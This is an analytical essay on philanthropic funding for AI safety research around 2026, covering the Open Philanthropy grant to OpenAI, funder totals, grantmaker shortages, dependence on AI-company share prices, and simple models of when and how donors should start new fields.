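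Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community works but don't compare it with a field that had other donors. Some insularity would probably have developed with other donors too, as it does in many specialised subjects. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a partial remedy that doesn't require new donors. Researchers would have to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check claims that now rest heavily on trust and reputation.

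### The grant to OpenAI

Another criticism is that some of the money meant for safety also helped companies build more powerful AI. The main example is the 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy promised $10 million a year for three years, which was almost as much as AI Impacts had just forecast for the whole field. Open Philanthropy noted on its grant page that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. At the end of 2016, AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers, who at $300,000 each would cost no more than $450,000 a year.

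Open Philanthropy said openly that its grant to OpenAI was meant to buy influence. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought that if anyone developed transformative AI within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risks. It also hoped that safety research at a leading laboratory would give the subject legitimacy and offer its researchers better careers. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

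In a later forum discussion, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a critic observed that the grant's supporters had left out the most important possible harm, which was that it sped up a dangerous race. Whether $30 million could have done so depends on how much OpenAI could have raised without it. Suppose, as another critic did, that each $1 million buys one experiment with a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in large investors. With $100 million from elsewhere, OpenAI's chance of at least one success would be

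1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

and the extra $30 million would raise it to 73 per cent. With $1 billion from elsewhere, success would be almost certain and the grant would make no difference.

Moskovitz thought OpenAI's position was closer to the second case, since its original backers, including Musk, had offered up to $1 billion. He also disliked the comparison with a lottery. He had seen investors pay for a good story and modest progress while on the board of Vicarious, another AI company. He saw no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm before 2019, in which case the grant may even have slowed it down. However, he was judging a grant made with his own money, and the backers' pledge was worth less than the same amount in cash.

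The benefits are as hard to measure as the harm. Moskovitz said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that legal reasons limited what anyone could disclose and that it is hard to show what one director changed. One defender of the grant pointed to OpenAI's promise in 2023 to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on alignment over four years. The reply was that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Computing power for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 0.06 per cent of the 2027 amount. The promise also came six years after the grant, so many other things could have caused it.

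The same defender thought that the $30 million mattered much less than the people who went to work at OpenAI. He estimated that staff with effective altruist motives had brought forward the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, although the grant caused few of them to join. He still favoured the grant because he thought those people had also made OpenAI focus more on safety. If a funder's endorsement steers even a few talented people towards a company, it could do more good or harm than the money.

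Similar problems arise with research that everyone calls safety research. McAleese counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among OpenAI's contributions to safety. The technique also made chatbots much more useful to customers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises governments and philanthropists to be more reluctant to fund research that does harm as well as good, and to consider whether companies are likely to fund it anyway.

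## Is AI safety research still short of funders in 2026?

In 2014 two institutes did nearly all of the field's work on $1.75 million. By November 2026 more than a dozen funders were paying for it, and five of them each expected to give at least $100 million that year. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public, is one of the smaller funders listed.

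| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that has since disappeared |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A ceiling for all its subjects |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | A job posting |
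| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly extrapolation from the year so far |

Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because $650 million of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, whose figures are all targets, ceilings or estimates.

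Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants itself. But even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons and the four smaller funders came from others in the table, removing it would cut the 2026 total by only $78 million, or 4 per cent. Adding grantees' announcements to funders' totals risks more double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, received more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. FAR.AI also makes its own grants from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it.

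Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) counts AI and biosecurity separately. It reports $168 million for AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026, plus more than $150 million for biosecurity so far this year. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work. The 2024 figure is more than two and a half times McAleese's estimate of $63.6 million, which he made before Coefficient Giving had published all its grants. The field therefore had more money in 2024 than the best estimate at the time suggested.

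These totals count commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total if they are counted when awarded, but only about $58 million a year if they are spread evenly. Spending is certainly rising, but more slowly than the totals.

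### A grant of $160 million

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded the largest of these grants, $160 million, to Resolution, a non-profit that began in June under the name Sequent. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, works on the theory of alignment with help from AI systems, which can now make real progress on theoretical problems. The grant is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the entire field in 2024, and about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a non-profit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

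According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the total is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The money will pay for computing and for salaries well above those at universities and other non-profits, though staff won't get the shares that AI companies offer. Resolution wants "a critical mass of world-class researchers" in several related areas. Kealey and Ricketts's model favours this kind of all-at-once start. Making the $52 million conditional limits the funder's loss if the researchers don't come.

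The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved another grant, of $10 million, to help him set up an institute. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Faster decisions will presumably lead to more mistakes, which can take years to recognise in research. Coefficient Giving thinks delay is worse, because it believes AI systems that transform the world may arrive within a few years.

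### Governments and AI companies

Governments have become large funders too. BetaKit reports that Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million (roughly US$200 million) to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. LawZero is building an AI system to monitor other AI systems, and part of the money will buy computing in Canada. Britain's Alignment Project is much smaller, with £27 million in total, but has made 60 grants, according to UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute. Some of that money comes from private backers, including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon.

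All of this is small compared with what the companies spend on AI itself. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and another $5 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months exceed $70 billion. Those commitments alone are about 38 times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

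Much of this computing serves paying customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller than the ratio implies. AI companies seldom disclose what they spend on safety, so that half of the comparison is mostly missing. McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year for the safety teams at four companies is about three years old and almost certainly far too low now. Companies also support outside research. Nvidia, for instance, has promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

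Whether the field is short of money depends on what another dollar would do, which a large ratio doesn't measure. Two groups disagree about what that dollar would do.

### The case for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it could usually point outside donors to grants that did 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main source of money. One reason was that Good Ventures declines some good opportunities. For example, some conservative groups that work on AI policy might not suit it. Coefficient Giving also said it had been slow to expand its technical grants and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, had been making technical grants.

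Another reason was that many grantees want only a minority of their money from one source. If an organisation won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. That second dollar isn't free, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it elsewhere. Suppose a dollar does v units of good at this organisation and 1 unit in Good Ventures' next-best grant. The outside donor's dollar then adds

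2v − 1

units. If v is 1.5 the donor's dollar does twice as much as Good Ventures' own, and if v is 3 it does five times as much. So this effect alone could account for the whole range if the organisations were moderately better than Good Ventures' next-best grants.

Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 donors in this field, so it was partly judging its own recommendations when it made the estimate. Both parts of the ratio have probably changed since then, because Coefficient Giving has nearly tripled its spending and other funders have arrived. Its comparison with climate change is also out of date. It estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. The same climate figures are only 5 to 8 times the total expected for AI safety in 2026.

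The argument about dependence is less out of date. Coefficient Giving made 72 per cent of the grants by value in Manifund's list for 2025 and expects to make 54 per cent in 2026. If the four least certain forecasts are halved, its share will be 65 per cent. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also funds other grantmakers. In 2026 he joined Jaan Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He is also one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, where donors share a panel of part-time evaluators. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down can apply to more funders than in 2016, but Moskovitz's money also supports several of them.

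Dependence matters most for work that the main funder dislikes or can't support. Around the start of 2025, the examples Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours listed in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* included more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem under American influence; political campaigns, which foundations can't legally fund; and most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act.

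Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Astralis, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from over a dozen donors to fund work in Europe and Asia. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Tallinn wants to support efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. But small funders also have dislikes. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew support for one researcher because of his public statements.

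A newer worry is that much of the incoming money comes from shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its programme on AI risks. By November it had published neither a list of that programme's grants nor a way to apply. If a non-profit that tests AI models gets half its budget from people whose wealth is in the company it tests, a damaging report could lower the share price and with it the next grant, even if no donor complains. Such donors would probably also be slower to fund campaigns to halt the work that made them rich.

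Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving donates the stakes it buys in AI companies to a malaria charity. So at least two funders think the conflict of interest is serious enough to give up money to avoid it. Nobody has measured whether this conflict changes what researchers publish.

### The case that people are the limit

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote, as it had a year earlier, that it would keep scaling as long as it found work worth backing, but it now emphasized that "staff time" was the main thing preventing it from doing more. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the study of early fields, made the same argument in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grant-maker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams to direct more than $30 million in the first year. When it hires one person fewer, he wrote,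 the money that person would have directed usually stays in an account for another year.

In March, his colleague Julian Hazell put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at only 30 to 60 (Hazell 2026, *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*). If that number still held, the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would come to between $31 million and $62 million per grantmaker.

Both were trying to recruit, so some caution is warranted. One reader, who had sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people like him part-time for a month or two, and they give away millions of dollars. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving should be short of grant-makers while good organisations are short of money.

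Muehlhauser gave several reasons. Some organisations were trying to diversify their funding, and money from other funders was scarcer than his. Others could use more money well, but not as well as the best alternatives. Coefficient Giving had recently funded others or had them in a queue, and lacked the staff to look at them again. He added that much of his team's work is finding gaps and recruiting someone to fill them, which takes far more time than judging applications.

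This exchange is probably more informative than either post. An organisation that wants to diversify its funding needs independent donors, and another grant-maker at Coefficient Giving wouldn't help. An organisation stuck in a queue needs more grant-makers. If an organisation's extra work falls below the bar, there is no shortage, at least by Coefficient Giving's standards. None of the three cases involves a general shortage of money, although there is no evidence of how many organisations fall into each.

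Part-time grant evaluation is expanding. Lightcone Commons has 15 part-time evaluators, who are expected to direct about $45 million in its first round, and it aims to hold a round every month. The first round's grants had not been published by 1 November, so it is too early to say whether part-time evaluators choose as well as full-time ones.

Founders are scarce too. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that Coefficient Giving often has to find someone to start a project it wants to fund. In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on their organisation's stage.

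The same argument has spread to philanthropy as a whole. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, argued that hundreds of billions of dollars of AI wealth would soon be available for giving, but that far too few people and organisations could use it. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. In *The Absorption Problem* he doubted that so much money would move, but agreed that charities couldn't handle that much. In 2020 GiveDirectly increased its annual giving from $40 million to about $250 million. It reached hundreds of thousands of families, but many staff burned out, and Allardice says they took risks he wouldn't take again.

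Allardice points out that a group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people have 45 lines of communication and 100 people have 4,950. He counts each new colleague as extra work for everyone who has to keep them informed, whereas in Kealey and Ricketts's model each new colleague makes everyone else's work more valuable. Both can be true, since researchers gain from a large field without belonging to a large organisation. That favours funding many groups over expanding a few, but funding many groups takes more founders and grant-makers.

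Replies to Ransohoff and Allardice questioned parts of this. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* agrees that more people must learn to allocate money, but disputes that the main question is whether enough projects exist that appeal to these donors. Fairless (2026), in *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, thought the problem in global health lay with individual organisations, because the field has many programmes that could use more money. He also thought it unrealistic to create organisations today and expect them to absorb billions next year. A commenter on his essay pointed out that humanitarian agencies have managed sudden growth for decades, for instance by releasing money in stages as projects show they can spend it. Resolution's conditional $52 million works similarly.

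AI safety has far fewer mature organisations than global health, so these lessons transfer only in part. It can, however, absorb money in an unusual way, by buying computing. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and Resolution plans to pay for AI systems that do some of the reasoning. A researcher who directs many AI agents can use much more money than one who works alone. But people still have to choose good questions and found organisations, and some of the money spent on computing goes to AI companies.

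### How much depends on share prices

Most of the money in Manifund's table doesn't depend on AI companies, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. The expected wave of new money would depend on them. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* in July, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors linked to Anthropic might have perhaps $400 billion to give away. He thought they might spend 10 per cent of that, or $40 billion, a year. He called both numbers highly uncertain, because they rest on the valuations of two companies.

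Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger, said that even in past waves of giving, the wealthy gave away only about 1 to 1.5 per cent of their assets a year. Private foundations must pay out 5 per cent a year. Donors can also use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for giving the money away. Berger had the impression that these funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich replied that, despite that average, some accounts sit untouched for decades. But he thought that donors who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to give quickly.

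Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. If it were a tenth, the field would get these sums, in billions of dollars a year:

| Share of assets given each year | Assets of $400 billion | Assets of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 per cent (Allardice's figure for the very wealthy) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 per cent (the minimum for private foundations) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 per cent (Berger's assumption) | 4.0 | 2.0 |

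Three of the six results exceed the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. In the worst case, the wave would add about an eighth to that amount. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* guesses that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 totaled less than $5 billion.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest sum in any stock market debut on record, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The price reached $115 during the first day and closed at about $97, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue. Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in early October, but by November some were considering $1.1 trillion. Associated Press' *Anthropic Set to Begin Trading as a $1.5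 Trillion Company* (2026) reported on the morning of the listing that investors were also worried about an AI bubble.

The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Forbes valued their holdings at about $20 billion each at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), which makes the pledges worth about $112 billion. They lost about $24 billion on paper between the first day's high and its close, or 13 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give this year. Each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering, a little over 1 per cent of their holdings, so very little of the wealth had become cash.

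OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026 but hasn't done so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the listing to deal with safety concerns, and The Paypers reports that it could come as early as 2027. In May, Ransohoff valued the foundation's 26 per cent stake at about $220 billion. By late September the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, less than 0.1 per cent of the stake's value.

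In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) observed that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This is partly convenient, because if AI progress stalls, share prices will probably fall and the field will need less money. But prices can also fall after a serious accident or a new law, when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

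Organisations that grow in expectation of the money may be left short if it doesn't arrive. Fairless compares the mood of 2026 with the talk of "megaprojects" before FTX collapsed. Anthropic is much sturdier than FTX was. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, but it still made an operating loss in the third quarter. Fairless advises charities to prefer plans they can reverse, and thinks the most likely outcome is that less money will arrive than people expect.

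### Where early money is still scarce

AI safety research as a whole now has enough other money that it no longer needs early funders. An established group with a good record can find several funders, and a group with a bold plan and a famous founder may get an answer in two weeks.

First grants to unknown people are harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and started with about $0.9 million. BlueDot has filled much of the gap. By 1 November it had made 1,181 small grants averaging about $3,000 and 95 career-change grants averaging about $59,000. These total $9.15 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a typical year. But Coefficient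 Giving is one of BlueDot's main supporters and has handed its own career-change programme over to BlueDot, so the number of independent places to apply has hardly grown.

A small experiment suggests how much demand is left. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, at an average of about $30,000. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost

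58 × $30,303 ≈ $1.8 million

or about a tenth of 1 per cent of what funders expect to give in 2026. Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, and an endorsement may have been a low bar. Still, no shortage of capital can explain a gap that small. Somebody has to read 581 applications for every million dollars, which takes about as much work as judging much larger grants. FAR.AI has the same problem. *Grantmaking*, its account of its own programme, says that it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it can't evaluate more. A newcomer without connections is the least likely to get a nomination.

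New subjects within the field also get little funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people. In its first round it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be harmed. Longview once advertised a fund for digital minds, but the fund no longer has a live page. These subjects have roughly the standing that AI safety had in 2014, but the people who work on them can apply to funders who already take strange ideas about AI seriously, an advantage AI safety lacked then. Topics with no link to AI have no such funders, and the grant-makers most used to backing odd ideas are busy with AI.

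## What should a philanthropist do if early money is scarce?

A donor who wants to start research fields has to choose a subject before there is much evidence about it, then decide how much to give, when, and whether to involve others. The arguments about these choices are stronger than the evidence, but some of the arguments can be tested with simple calculations.

### What would happen without the gift

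The usual advice is to look for neglected subjects, because a field's first few grants can pay for its best people and most obvious projects. But some subjects get little money for good reason. A neglected subject is more promising if other funders' rules would explain the neglect. In FreakTakes, Eric Gilliam argues that NIH panels favour consensus work in existing fields, and that venture capitalists want profits within ten years. He concludes that neither group is likely to start a new field or to pay for enough new instruments in biology.

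A donor also has to guess what others would have paid. Take a donor with $10 million who values a new field at 40 and its own next-best grants at 20. It values whatever another funder would otherwise do with $10 million at only 5. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that this other funder would start the field five years from now, and that the delay would cost a quarter of the field's value, leaving 30. Without the gift, the donor can expect 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the field. With the gift, it gets the full 40, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it has freed the other funder's money, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The gift therefore adds

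40 − 18 + 3 = 25

This is much less than 40 but still more than 20, so the donor should pay. It should keep its money if the chance of a later funder is above 80 per cent. It should also do so if the delay would do no harm, because the gift would then add only 19.

The result also depends on how much the donor values the other funder's grants. If the donor valued them as highly as its own, its gift would add 34, and still 30 even if the other funder were certain to step in. Donors therefore needn't worry much about displacing like-minded funders.

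Nobody can measure the 60 per cent, but a donor can ask who else has considered the subject and why they decided against funding it, and can check whether a large funder has a programme in a related field. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, wrote that he wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

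Funders can easily make the opposite mistake and claim credit for money that would have come anyway. *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* (Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig, 2026) describes a World Bank trust fund, with the Tanoto and Gates foundations as founding donors, that "catalyzed" $14.6 billion of Indonesian government spending on preventing stunted growth in children. The government would presumably have spent much of that without the fund.

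### One field or many

In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky used "hits-based giving" to mean backing many risky projects, expecting most to achieve little and a few to more than make up for the rest. Gilliam draws the opposite lesson from Warren Weaver's years at the Rockefeller Foundation. He says Weaver "did next to no diversification" and gave a carefully chosen field everything it needed.

Whether a funder should spread its money across many fields or concentrate it on a few depends on whether each field needs a minimum sum. Suppose a funder has $100 million, one candidate field in five is worth having, and each field needs $50 million to get through its early years. If the funder gives $10 million to each of ten fields, all ten fail unless someone else provides the rest. If it picks two fields at random and funds both in full, it can expect 0.4 successes.

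It could also spend $2 million on a trial of each of the ten fields and then put $50 million into one that looks good. If the trials always told good fields from bad ones, the funder would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent chance of finding at least one good field, so it could expect 0.89 successes and have $30 million left. But early results are mostly negative even for ideas that later succeed. If the trials passed every good field and a quarter of the bad ones, only half of the fields that passed would be good, and expected successes would fall to 0.5. That is still a little better than choosing blindly, and it costs much less.

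A subject that needs only a few scholars and a book has hardly any minimum funding requirement, so many small bets are better. Gilliam accepts something like this in a footnote. He thinks even $1 billion a year might be enough to diversify in cheaper subjects such as computational law or experimental history.

Weaver concentrated most of his budget on one field, but spread that money among many people through dozens of modest grants. He used the remaining 20 per cent or so to explore subjects that might come next.

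A foundation that counts everyone's benefit has little reason to avoid risk for its own sake, because a success is worth the same to the world whichever foundation funded it. It does matter that foundations don't all bet on the same field. Gilliam suggests that the new AI philanthropists should fund several people like Weaver at once, each with their own subject and plenty of freedom. He also thinks that most foundations would lose patience or fire the officer before the work succeeded. They may sometimes be right to, because we hear mainly about the concentrated bets that worked. Historians are unlikely to write about a funder that put 80 per cent of its money into a field that died.

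### When to leave

If a field can become self-supporting, a funder who leaves too soon wastes most of the money. But a field may look worst just before it improves. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, began its work on tobacco in the early 1990s by supporting policy analysis and state coalitions. Five years later, teenage smoking had gone up. A fixed five-year limit would have ended the programme at this low point. Instead, according to Nothmann and colleagues, the foundation responded by widening its effort and helping to launch the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Youth smoking in the United States has fallen by 94 per cent since 1996. Taxes and regulation also contributed, and nobody knows how much of the fall is due to the foundation.

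A funder can avoid this by tying its exit to events instead of a date. A good sign is that an institution with no special enthusiasm for the subject, such as a medical school or a government panel, has started to pay for posts out of its ordinary budget. The funder can then leave gradually. If it cuts $10 million of annual funding by $2 million each year, other funders have five years to replace it.

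The exit also has to be believable. Other funders have a strong reason to wait if they expect the first one to stay whenever the field is in trouble, but they may not want to join at all if they expect it to leave whatever happens. Pooled funds avoid some of this problem because they don't close when one funder leaves. For example, Mosaic, which helps American environmental groups work together, launched with support from more than a dozen funders and has given $32 million in 418 grants, an average of about $77,000.

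### Give now or later

The philosopher Toby Ord set out some general rules in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one may find that another mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too early. Recruiting and training are better done early, because an hour of early movement-building could bring in a hundred hours of later work. He guessed that early work on growth, or on choosing a better direction, could be worth ten times as much as the same work later. He also thought research should start early when each stage depends on the one before, but he was least sure of this.

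Ord's factors of ten are guesses, but his reasoning suggests that the first donors to a field should pay mainly for people and meetings, and be wary of large projects that depend on one theory. MIRI's early technical programme, which put little emphasis on deep learning, is a plausible example of the nearsightedness he described. But Ord accepted that a field also needs some early research to show that the problem is real and to win academic respect. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and this hurt them.

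When Ord wrote that advice, the experts he cited put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A five-year project that is useful only if it finishes before such AI arrives therefore keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value, and a new field that needs until 2038 to become useful keeps about half. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord thinks it remains their best option about half the time. He mentions that AI governance, which a colleague was trying to found when they met ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners.

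A donor who expects larger funders to arrive has another reason to give early. Kaufman imagines having $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. The second $100,000 would add 9 per cent to the charity's money if he gave it this year, but only 1 per cent next year.

Commenters replied that the $10 million might never come. That matters less than it seems. Suppose each doubling of the charity's yearly budget does the same amount of good, and that other donors will give $10 million next year with probability q and otherwise $1 million again. Giving everything now is better than splitting it if

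ln(1.2/1.1) > q·ln(10.1/10) + (1 − q)·ln(1.1/1)

which holds whenever q is above about 10 per cent. One commenter put the chance that Anthropic would never list its shares at 50 per cent, and the company listed them within a year, though its staff have yet to give most of the money. The calculation suits an established charity better than a new field. A charity that gets less than it hoped for can shrink, whereas a field that stops short of its critical mass may disappear, so its backers should keep enough in reserve to finish what they start.

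Other writers want donors to hold on to most of their money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think that donors who take seriously the possibility of AI systems rapidly improving AI could see their investments grow 10-fold to 100-fold. They think most giving should happen during that period of rapid improvement rather than before it. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggests in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of its money before the end of 2029, while Manifund suggests 30 to 50 per cent.

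Manifund's main argument for giving now is that other donors hold AI shares too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of all the funding this year. If the donor waited and its shares grew tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others might give from the same shares would also grow, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be only 1 per cent of that. Manifund also argues that organisations need years to learn what works and to earn trust, which later money can't buy quickly. This second argument applies especially well to new fields. But Manifund has an interest in donors giving now, because it runs a platform for doing so, and both sides are guessing about unprecedented events.

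Waiting can make sense even without such returns. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled two funders of the same cause who differ only in how much they discount the future. Each has a fixed budget and can give it away or invest it. Suppose each has $100 million and doubling the yearly spending always does the same amount of good. A funder that discounts the future at 7 per cent a year would, if it were alone, give away 7 per cent of its fund each year, and one that discounts at 2 per cent would give away 2 per cent. If they support the same cause and both fix their plans in advance, the impatient funder starts by paying $9 million a year, and the patient one pays nothing for

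ln(1 + 7/2) / 0.07 ≈ 21 years

The patient funder waits because the impatient one is already spending more in the early years than the patient funder would choose. If the impatient funder can move first, it spends even faster, since it knows the patient one will cover the later years. Early money may therefore have to come from impatient funders, and a wealthy foundation that holds back isn't necessarily shirking.

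New fields may lose more from delay than the cause in this model does. In the first example, a five-year delay reduced the field's value by a quarter. Over that time, $10 million invested at 5 per cent would grow by about 28 per cent. A donor who waited could therefore expect to do 0.75 × 1.28 = 0.96 times as much good as one who started at once. That assumes the extra money would do as much good per dollar, which is doubtful if good founders are scarce.

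Money saved for later giving also has to be given away eventually. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) report in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion. These funds pay out about a quarter of it each year, but a substantial part of that only moves to other donor-advised funds. The firms that run the funds usually charge fees on the money they hold, so they gain nothing when donors give it away. Allardice and Goldberg both run organisations that would like donors to give the money sooner.

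Some reformers want to require a minimum payout. Trammell found that such a rule can be almost as bad for a small, patient funder as losing its whole fund when most other money in its cause comes from impatient funders. He also notes that impatient funders may doubt that patient funders will ever spend their money. A patient donor can reduce that doubt by announcing the date or event at which it will start spending.

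### Getting others to pay at the same time

A lead funder can make its gift conditional on others giving too. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders gave another $10 million. According to Manifund, the launch post listed about $14 million from others, so the condition could be met. An offer like this removes the fear of paying alone, though the others might have given anyway.

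Matching works in a similar way. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security. He will add up to $5 million more, apparently at $1 for every $2 that others give. Suppose a dollar does v units of good in the prize and 1 unit wherever Tallinn would otherwise have spent it. Someone else's dollar then adds

1.5v − 0.5

units instead of v. If v is 2, the match raises the dollar's effect from 2 to 2.5. If v is 1, the match does nothing. It also does nothing if Tallinn would have put all the money into the prize in any case.

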